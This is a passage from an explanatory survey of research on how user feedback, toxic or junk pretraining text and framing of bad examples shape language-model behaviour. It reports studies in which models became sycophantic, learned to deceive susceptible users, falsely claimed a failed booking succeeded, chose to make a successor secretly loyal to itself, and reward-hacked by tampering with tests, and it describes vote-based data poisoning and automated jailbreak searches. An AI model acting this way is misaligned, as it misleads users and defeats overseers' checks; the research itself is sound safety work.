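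Dropping adversarial conversations also discards the chatbot's good replies, a loss the table leaves out. Raters judged 77 per cent of the chatbot's replies in those conversations, or roughly 617,000, to be good. These are examples of a chatbot responding acceptably to difficult people, which a developer needs if the next version is to handle abuse well. Instead of dropping whole conversations, Xu and colleagues tried to sort the chatbot's good replies from its bad ones.

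### BlenderBot 3x

The researchers first compared ways of training a small version of the model on the data, using an automatic judge trained on human ratings to score its replies. Training the model to imitate everything users had written lowered the share of replies the judge accepted from about 83 to 79 per cent. Imitating all of the chatbot's own past replies raised the share slightly, to 84 per cent. It reached 90 per cent when the researchers used the judge to sort those past replies into good and bad, then trained the model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely.

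This comparison is biased in the method's favor because the same judge helped choose the training examples and scored the results. However, overlap with expert-written replies, a separate measure, also improved somewhat.

The judge's accuracy depended mostly on paid raters. A judge trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from the public was right 80.7 per cent of the time. Removing users whose votes looked unreliable raised this to 82 per cent. A judge trained on about 23,000 paid ratings was right 88.8 per cent of the time, and adding the public's votes raised this only to 89.2 per cent. The test counted a judgement as right when it matched the agreed view of three paid raters, which gave paid ratings an advantage. Still, the public seems to have contributed mainly through its conversations, and its votes added little once Meta had paid for better ratings.

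Hostile users' votes were more reliable than one might expect. Paid raters agreed with 81 per cent of the thumbs-up votes in adversarial conversations, compared with 92 per cent in standard ones. Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate its replies honestly, so a developer shouldn't assume that rude users also cast false votes.

Training on good and bad replies improved the small model's conversation but did not make it safer. In the most hostile conversations, 64 per cent of the original model's replies were safe, compared with 60 per cent after the training. The researchers then taught it to answer abuse with a stock sentence suggesting a change of subject. Almost all its replies became safe, but it used the sentence so often in harmless conversations that the judge accepted only 40 per cent of its replies.

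The approach that worked varied the stock sentence to mention the topic at hand and penalised the model for using it when nothing was wrong. More than 99 per cent of replies in the most hostile conversations were then safe, and ordinary conversation didn't suffer. The model needed examples of both when to be cautious and when not to be. The same safety classifier picked the unsafe examples for training and judged the final replies, so the true figure may be lower.

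Meta also retrained this classifier on the BlenderBot 3 conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding unsafe messages and penalises false alarms, its score on new messages from the demo rose from 51 to 98. The older version had learned from several existing collections, including attacks written by paid workers, so the improvement is good evidence that real hostile input can teach a system things that laboratory material doesn't. The size of the improvement is probably exaggerated, though, because the older classifier had been screening the demo's replies, so any unsafe reply in the data was one it had already missed. The new version's score on one of the laboratory collections also fell, from 86 to 79.

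The full-sized model, BlenderBot 3x, went through three rounds of training on good and bad replies. The researchers were more cautious about hostile users with this model. If someone had written unsafe messages, they kept only the examples of bad replies from that person's conversations. This also removed cases in which the chatbot had answered an abusive user well.

Paid raters judged 94.4 per cent of BlenderBot 3x's replies to be good, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. They rated replies in 213 conversations that the researchers had selected because the preceding messages were safe. The improvement is therefore evidence that Meta could learn from a partly hostile public without making ordinary conversation worse, but it doesn't measure how BlenderBot 3x responds to hostile users.

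Both chatbots are far less capable than current models, and a developer today could use a much better automatic judge. That would help with abuse and nonsense, which a good judge can detect, but it would help less when users sincerely like a reply that is bad for them.

### When honest votes mislead

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

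OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' votes contributed to sycophancy. OpenAI's post-training includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

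Adding votes as an extra signal can change what the model learns. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on votes, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 80 per cent and votes 20 per cent, the honest reply wins by 0.88 to 0.74. If the two have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.80 to 0.70, even if everyone votes honestly.

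OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. These changes included the votes, a different use of memory, and more recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of each change, so the votes likely contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

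The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their votes, preferences and usage with those of people on the old version. These users liked the update, but a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and the release process had no test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

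Filtering out trolls would have done little here, because the users were giving their honest opinions. They judged a reply shortly after reading it, often before they could know whether the advice was good.

### Models that learn whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on votes can also produce a model that misleads only the people who reward it for doing so. Such a model is harder to notice than one that flatters everyone.

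Researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on votes from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, to the model, which was acting as a therapist. Most users voted for sensible advice, but some voted for replies that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users voted this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

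Treating the two groups differently could earn the model more approval than a compromise between them. The different treatment also makes the problem hard to find. If a model gives harmful encouragement in 80 per cent of its conversations with 2 per cent of users, only 1.6 per cent of all conversations contain any. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

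One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75 per cent of the data, the harmful behaviour largely remained. The model scored better on the standard tests, though, so a developer might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The other remedy used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training, regardless of the user's vote. This often helped, but it had an odd effect in a setting where the chatbot was supposed to book travel and the booking system failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The filter stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter let these remarks through because none of them looks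 harmful on its own.

These results come from simulations, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to approve of bad replies. Real people are less consistent, and many who welcome bad advice may later complain about it. But the finding does not require susceptible users to be common, and some real users surely do reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. The targeting also persisted when the researchers left out the explicit statement that these users were gullible. Repeating the experiment ethically with real people would be difficult, so direct evidence may have to come from companies' records.

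### Planting false information with votes

Users can also poison training data through their votes. Developers have tended to consider this a small risk because ordinary users can only vote on the model's outputs, not write the training examples. They have also assumed that one person's votes are outweighed by everyone else's.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that an attacker using only prompts and votes could change what a model later told other people. In their experiments, the attack led models to describe an imaginary animal as real, repeat false financial news and write insecure code. It needed only hundreds of interactions and did not noticeably lower the models' scores on general tests, so a routine check of their abilities would have missed it.

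A separate experiment measured how much this kind of training can change a model's beliefs about facts when an attacker can edit the data directly. The model chose the planted falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93 per cent of open ones. These figures are an upper limit for an attacker who can only vote, but they undermine the idea that training on preferences affects only a model's tone and manners.

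The experiments used small models and small training sets. In the main tests, 10 per cent of 2,000 examples were poisoned, a far larger share than one person could supply to a service with millions of users. The attack's success at that scale would depend on whether the attacker needs a certain share of the data or just a certain number of examples. Hillel and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that success depends on the number of malicious examples, not their proportion. If that also holds for votes, a larger service would not be much harder to poison than a small one.

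Votes may differ from documents in this respect, because other users might vote the opposite way on the same question. This would protect a model's answers about popular subjects better than its answers about obscure ones. Thousands of people may correct a false claim about a president, but perhaps nobody else will ask about a minor company or an unusual programming library.

### Safeguards when training on live use

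Despite these problems, companies have good reasons to keep using votes. They cost almost nothing, and OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI therefore responded to the GPT-4o episode by changing how it checks its models. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when users' ratings are good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

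The most useful of these changes is probably being willing to overrule the votes. A developer needs a measure of quality that hostile or easily pleased users can't influence, and in Meta's project the paid ratings provided one. Meta's results suggest that a developer doesn't need many of them. The project's automatic judge did slightly better with fewer than 2,000 paid ratings and no public votes than with all 94,000 votes.

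Developers could also limit how many votes from one account enter the training data, which would force an attacker to open many accounts. This would not address the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' study, who might each vote only once. To check whether a model gives such users worse advice, a developer could send it the same request with different descriptions of the user and compare the answers. The tests would have to resemble the conversations used in training, because the general tests missed the behaviour.

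Developers also have to decide how often to retrain. Frequent updates let a model adapt quickly, but they leave less time to inspect the data, and each new version influences the votes that train the next one. Ju and colleagues studied a single round of training and left open whether errors would grow over several rounds. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

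OpenAI could undo its update by returning to the previous version of GPT-4o. A company that retrains continually would also need to know which votes went into each version and be able to remove them. Otherwise it could restore an older model and then train the same fault back into it.

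## Does toxic or junk text in pretraining damage a model?

Pretraining is much harder to undo than a round of training on users' votes, because every later stage builds on it and repeating it is expensive. Many developers therefore remove toxic pages from the corpus before they begin. Whether this helps depends on what else the filtering removes and how well post-training could have dealt with the toxicity anyway.

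### What a toxicity filter takes away

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different selections from two public collections of text. They scored the documents with Perspective API, an automatic tool that rates how likely a text is to be toxic from 0 to 1. They removed every document above a threshold, trained a model on the rest, and repeated this with stricter thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

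The models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output when given provocative prompts. They were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after every model received extra training on that task. The models trained with the inverse filter recognised toxicity best on every dataset.

Filtering out toxic text also lowered scores on most kinds of questions unrelated to toxicity. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39 per cent of the data and reduced the average question-answering score by 2.7 per cent. Longpre and colleagues note that having less data may explain the drop, but two of their other results suggest it isn't the whole explanation. A quality filter removed 54 per cent of the data, and the average score rose by 0.7 per cent. The inverse toxicity filter removed 8 per cent, and the score rose by 1.7 per cent.

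The kind of text the filter removes probably matters too. Toxic documents in these collections were longer than average and scored higher for quality. Books in particular combine well-edited sentences with strong language and sex. When the researchers left books out of one collection, about 7 per cent of the text, toxic output fell by about 6 per cent, while recognition of toxicity fell by only about 1 per cent.

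The study used small models without the usual post-training. It shows how toxic text affects a base model, but developers also need to know how the finished chatbot behaves.

### Why rare features are hard to suppress

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that more toxic text in pretraining might make a model's final output less toxic, because post-training could then suppress toxicity more precisely. Their argument depends on how a model represents its training text.

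A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature of the text, such as being in French or being insulting, often corresponds to a direction in that space. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another, and some overlap.

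Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of a feature as its overlap with the feature closest to it:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over every other feature j

Here v_i and v_j are the two directions, each with length 1. Their product is 0 if they are at right angles, and its absolute value is 1 if they lie along the same line. Suppose the directions for toxicity and for medical talk about sex have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the model one step away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 of a step away from medical talk about sex. If the overlap were 0.3, the side effect would be less than half as large.

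The researchers suspected that training on a heavily cleaned corpus leaves toxicity badly entangled with other features, because a model gains little from using a separate direction for something rare in its data. They first tested this on a toy model that had to represent twelve patterns in four dimensions. Even the best possible arrangement leaves at least one feature with an entanglement of 0.43 or more, and in practice the typical figure was about 0.8. Patterns that the researchers made rare were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell sharply towards the average as the researchers added examples. The patterns were meaningless sequences, so this experiment shows that rarity can cause entanglement, but not whether it does so for insults.

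### Adding 4chan on purpose

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They used C4, a large collection of filtered web pages, as the clean part of the corpus and added posts from 4chan, one of the anonymous message boards whose users had joined the attack on Tay. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent, in steps of 5.

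The researchers gave every model the same amount of clean text, which avoids the main uncertainty in Longpre and colleagues' results. However, the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall (up to 25.7 billion words and word pieces, compared with 20.1 billion). The researchers trained two models on each mixture to reduce the influence of chance.

General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2 per cent without 4chan data to 32.8 per cent when 4chan made up a fifth of the corpus, then fell to 31.4 per cent at a quarter. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so all of these models were weak on this test. The models got steadily better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan data increased.

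Li and colleagues used *probes* to test whether toxicity had become easier to find inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell toxic from harmless text using only the numbers in one part of the model. If it succeeds, that part must represent toxicity in a form that is easy to separate from other things. The researchers trained a probe on each of the model's several hundred attention heads, the small components that pass information between words, using 8,960 texts that people had rated for toxicity.

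The probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25 per cent 4chan data than in the clean one, but the improvement was more noticeable among the best heads. These heads matter most for *steering*, which changes a model's internal numbers while it writes, but not its weights. Li and colleagues chose 30 heads and shifted their output away from toxicity at each word, by a small, medium or large amount.

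### Untreated and treated models

The table shows how toxic the models' continuations were on Toxigen, a set of prompts that includes hostile text about 13 minority groups. Perspective API scored the continuations, and its scores appear here on a scale from 0 to 100. *Loss* is the average pretraining penalty, −log p, on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means the model is worse at predicting language.

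| Treatment | Clean corpus: toxicity | Clean corpus: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 2.71 |
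| Preference training | 38.86 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model whose pretraining data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, as Longpre and colleagues' results would predict. With every treatment, it was the less toxic of the two. Weak steering lowered its toxicity score by about 33 points and the clean model's by about 5, with almost no effect on loss.

Strong steering nearly eliminated the 4chan model's toxicity, but it also raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the probability the model gave to the correct next word fell by almost half on average. A model whose language is breaking down may also score well on toxicity simply because it no longer writes coherent insults, so it is fairer to compare settings that do similar damage. At similar losses (2.85 and 2.88), the 4chan model with medium steering was still much less toxic than the clean model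 with strong steering, scoring about 8 compared with 20.

Few developers rely on steering, so the last two rows matter more in practice. After *supervised fine-tuning* on examples of good replies, the 4chan model was less than 2 points better than the clean one, a small gain from a large change to the corpus. After *preference training* (direct preference optimisation) on pairs of better and worse replies, it was about 11 points better. One possible reason is that preference training includes examples of what to avoid, which may help most when the model already represents the unwanted quality clearly. The experiment did not test this.

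Adding more 4chan data reduced toxicity only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 per cent of the corpus and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's score. With preference training, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15 per cent. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment, and describe 25 per cent as deliberately exaggerated.

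They also tried an automated attack that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded on 80 per cent of 200 requests against the clean model and 82 per cent against the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46 and 38.5 per cent. The difference between the steered models is 15 requests, too few to establish that 4chan data made the model harder to attack. Of the steering settings, the strong one also damages the model's language most.

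### Would it hold for a larger model?

All these toxicity scores come from one automatic scorer. At its usual cut-off of 0.5, it agrees with human raters 88 per cent of the time, according to a figure cited in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026). Because the scorer changes over time, Saglam and Kalogerias recalculated the scores of every method they compared. The comparison within Li and colleagues' study may still be sound, but its scores can't be compared directly with those from another year.

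The size of the 4chan model's advantage also depends on the prompts. The probes were trained on Toxigen texts, so a second set, Real Toxicity Prompts, is a more independent check. With weak steering, the clean model scored 24.83 on these prompts and the 4chan model scored 20.09. That advantage of about 5 points is much smaller than the 20 points on Toxigen.

The corpora were also unusual. C4 had already been filtered, and 4chan is one extreme source with its own slang and favourite targets. An ordinary collection of web pages, forums and novels falls between the two in toxicity, and probably contains enough insults for a model to learn what they are. The results are therefore a better argument against removing all toxic text than for collecting more of it.

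No one appears to have published a replication of the 4chan experiment with a larger model. Cost is one likely reason. In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), pretraining a single model with 6.9 billion weights took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, and even that model is far behind the leading ones. Larger models have more dimensions and are trained on far more text, so a rare feature might be represented by a clear direction even without added toxic text. They also go through much longer post-training, which could reduce the effect of differences between pretraining corpora. Either change could weaken the benefit of adding toxic text.

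### Short, popular posts

Text can harm a model without being abusive. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four existing chat models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, on Twitter posts. They defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens (words or word pieces) and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or shares. Under the second definition, junk posts were those that another language model classified as sensational or superficial. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76 per cent of the time.

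After this training, the researchers gave every model the same short course in following instructions. They then varied the share of short, popular posts in the training of one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Test | Before training | 0% junk | 20% junk | 50% junk | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
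| Risk of following harmful instructions (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

The decline is large at high proportions of junk. In most of its wrong answers, the model went straight to a conclusion without reasoning, a natural habit to pick up from text that doesn't explain anything. At 20 per cent junk, though, the results were almost the same as with none. A developer can therefore infer little from the pure-junk figures about a general corpus in which such posts are a small part.

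The control posts, which were long and ignored, also made the model less safe, raising its risk score from 61.4 to 68. When junk was defined by quality instead, the control posts raised the score to 83.8 and the junk posts to 84.4, so almost all of the harm in that comparison came from continuing to train on tweets at all. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless extra training can weaken a model's safety training, as earlier researchers had found.

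Length and popularity had different effects when the researchers separated them. Short posts raised the risk score by 28.6 points over long ones, while popular posts raised it by only 6.4 over ignored ones. But popularity did more harm to reasoning. The number of likes isn't in the text, so popular posts presumably differ from ignored ones in some way that neither length nor the quality rating captures.

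The damage was also hard to repair. The researchers increased the later instruction training from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which together had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The model still scored about 17 points worse than the original on both reasoning and harmful instructions. The researchers deliberately used general-purpose examples, so a developer who used examples aimed at these faults might do better.

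These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' findings. Most of the junk was not toxic, and at the highest dose it made up an entire phase of training. The models were also trained on it after they had learned to refuse harmful requests, whereas Li and colleagues added 4chan data during the original pretraining and treated the model afterwards. Someone who trains a finished assistant on raw social media posts should expect it to lose some of its safety training, even if the same posts would have helped during pretraining.

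### Descriptions of bad behaviour

A model may also learn from what people write about AI. If most stories and articles describe AI systems that deceive people, a model that learns it is an AI might deceive people too. Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining models on data that differed only in its text about AI.

The researchers trained four models, the first on an ordinary corpus. For the second, they filtered out most text about AI, which was about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added about 1 per cent of invented documents to the ordinary corpus, using stories of AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well under pressure for the other. Each model then answered questions that described a dilemma and offered two actions. In one question, the AI had to decide whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to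 its own.

The ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. The figure was 51 per cent after extra text about bad AI, 31 per cent after filtering, and 9 per cent after extra text about good AI. The first two models barely differed from chance, which would give 50 per cent. On questions that the invented documents had not covered, both of them chose the bad action 40 per cent of the time, while the model given extra text about good AI chose it 6 per cent of the time.

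Filtering helped these models, then, but much less than adding good examples. The good examples were not sheltered ones. Many described an AI system that considered doing something harmful and decided against it, so the model read about the temptation as well as the right choice. (How much the presentation of a bad example matters is a separate question, to which other experiments speak more directly.)

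More surprisingly, after all the models received the same post-training, including 150,000 examples about safety, the one that had read more about bad AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target, the effect Li and colleagues described. This would be the closest thing to support from a larger model, but the documents were about scheming AI, not abusive people, and pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run to check for chance. The safety examples also dealt mainly with misuse and toxicity, so it isn't obvious why they would have had this effect on questions about deception and power.

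### The end of pretraining counts for more

The same project shows that timing matters. In tests before post-training, the invented documents had the largest effect when models were trained on them last. After post-training, adding about 500 million tokens of good examples in the final 1 per cent of training worked nearly as well as spreading more than ten times as many throughout training. The model trained on the late examples chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the other.

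Late exposure can harm as well as help. Text about bad AI did more harm when it came late, and in some of these variants the harm persisted through post-training. The apparent benefit of early bad text can't be taken as a general rule, even within this set of models.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a related comparison of two models. One finished pretraining on 500 million tokens of web text and the other on the same amount of text about safety, and both then had the same post-training. The researchers measured erosion, the loss of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On one standard set of harmful requests, erosion was 11.8 for the web-text model and 7.2 for the safety-text model. On another set, it was 51.2 and 35.7, respectively.

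The safety text itself contained harmful material, including word-for-word copies of 185 of the 1,000 harmful prompts in one test. The researchers removed all the overlapping prompts before scoring that test. They had also shown the model the same 219 million tokens more than once, so they checked whether repetition explained the result. A single pass gave most of the benefit.

These results make it reasonable for developers to filter more strictly in the final phase. Forum arguments and insults that do little harm among hundreds of billions of other words could have much more influence at the end, when fewer other examples remain to counter them. Experiments on the final phase also take the least compute, because several versions can start from the same early run.

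### Knowledge a model never had

The case for filtering is strongest for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the text they used to train models with 6.9 billion weights. They wanted a safeguard for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can teach such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but someone else can train the refusals away.

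Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of technical terms. More than 90 per cent of the corpus passed this step and needed no further checks. A small classifier then identified which flagged documents were about the dangerous subject. Both steps together used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of all documents.

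The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and no worse on unrelated ones. When the test didn't show a list of possible answers, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid a leading post-training safeguard, but it had no effect on the filtered models. A safeguard added after pretraining seems to hide knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has much less of that knowledge.

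The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one, so filtering does little if the model can search the web. None of the defences they tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text. The questions were also multiple-choice or simple completions about fairly harmless related facts, and knowing those facts is far from being able to make a weapon.

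O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the dangerous subject, hoping that a misinformed model would be even safer than an ignorant one. Instead, training on them often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. If so, a model can learn something useful from text on a subject even when every claim in it is wrong.

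### Why manners are different

O'Brien and colleagues recognised that their success with filtering seems to conflict with the work on toxicity. Li and colleagues, like Maini and colleagues (2025), had found that models filtered for toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini's models, they found that filtering had not made the models consistently harder to retrain for harm, and that an attacker could still get harmful replies by putting a series of harmful examples in the prompt.

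They propose that the difference is between knowledge and *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. A laboratory method consists of particular facts in a particular order, and relatively few documents contain them. A model that has never read those documents can't easily work out the method from the rest of its training data. But a model doesn't need such specific facts to be rude. It can put together an insult from ordinary words and the many quarrels in novels and news reports, as the Korean chatbot Luda did when it called a group of people disgusting without using a slur.

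This also explains why filtering has such different effects on safety. A model that lacks the knowledge to do something dangerous is safe in that respect, whether or not it recognises the request. Staying polite under attack, though, is a skill that depends on recognising what the other person is doing. A model trained on very little abuse may miss a veiled insult or repeat it without recognising it as one. It will also encounter abuse as soon as it is released. Hostile users can type insults themselves, but to give a model dangerous knowledge it lacks, they first have to find a web page that contains it.

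O'Brien and colleagues call their explanation speculation, and nobody has tested it directly. A good test would train the same model with each kind of filter, give both versions the same post-training, and then try the same attacks on them. Until then, the difference in results could partly reflect the models used, since the toxicity studies O'Brien and colleagues discuss involved models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Their explanation still fits the evidence better than a general rule that bad data helps or harms a model.

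On this view, the findings conflict little. Longpre's and Li's groups agree that toxic text makes an untreated model more toxic and better at recognising toxicity. They differ mainly because Li's group then treated the model. The junk posts did damage when added late in training and in large amounts, and the biology filter removed facts without changing attitudes. The remaining disagreement is over how much toxic text is useful when a capable model receives full modern post-training. Companies may have evidence on this, but O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mentioned filtering harmful text did not specify precisely what they removed or how they measured the result.

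Some material is both risky and useful to train on. A message that pressures a teenager into sending pictures contains both techniques a manipulator could copy and warning signs a chatbot would need to notice. Tice and colleagues raise a similar problem with articles on how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. They suggest filtering such material selectively and adding more examples of good behaviour. A developer could remove detailed manipulation manuals and keep victims' accounts, which describe the same behaviour but are much less useful to a manipulator.

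## Does it matter how bad examples are presented?

A manipulation manual and a victim's account can describe the same trick, but they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of framing. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment varied the amount of toxic text but not its framing. A more direct test is to train two copies of a model on the same bad replies and change only the requests that come before them. Betley and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in Nature in 2026, and found that the requests made a large difference.

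### Insecure code

The researchers took finished chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on programming requests. Every reply in the training data contained code with a security weakness that the user hadn't asked for and the reply didn't mention. Afterwards, the models also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. This spread from one narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

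About 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to a set of ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, were misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that the figure rose to 65 per cent when the questions resembled programming tasks. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen programming model, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), but other researchers have since produced it in smaller models by training them on bad advice.

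Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that a teaching request gives the insecure code an innocent explanation. Without that explanation, the replies fit an assistant that wants to harm its users, and such an assistant would also give bad medical advice.

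But the teaching requests didn't completely remove the problem. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* turns the teaching control into a general method. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, trains the model as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups described the method in October 2025.

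In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits and used them on other subjects. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

The training penalty, −log p, helps explain this. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a Spanish reply to an English question. The penalty is about 6.9, and training can reduce it a lot by making Spanish more likely everywhere. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 9 in 10, the penalty is only about 0.1, so changing the model's general preference for English would reduce it very little. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn to use them.

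Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching a small model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well against Spanish as the direct instruction had. The sentence had no such effect before the model learned the association. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples nearly eliminated the broader misbehaviour, although the model still wrote insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault had no benefit. Training on harmless but eccentric opinions, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also unexpectedly made a model misaligned, and the malicious instruction helped there too.

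### Inoculating against real abuse

The other group's paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tried the method on toxic text from real people. The researchers collected about 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, and chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic. They wanted a model to learn the persuasion without the abuse.

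In one experiment, researchers asked the model for a mean or harassing reply during training and an ordinary one in use. Four of the five training instructions tested made the model less abusive than normal training followed by a request to be respectful. Stronger wording worked better, and "very mean and disrespectful" worked better than "harassing". An automatic judge also rated the replies slightly more persuasive, although politeness alone may have raised its ratings.

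The instructions that worked best were generally those that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training. Such instructions can be hard to find for models that already have safety training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that common inoculation instructions often failed to produce bad advice at all, possibly because the model refused. Telling the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

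Small changes in wording can also matter. In a test of whether a model would agree with wrong answers to maths problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better as an inoculation than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave when asked to. The developer also has to know before training what the bad behaviour is, which is easier for insults than for subtle manipulation.

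### Anthropic's reward-hacking study

The AI company Anthropic has used inoculation in training its Claude models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. These models became misaligned in other ways.

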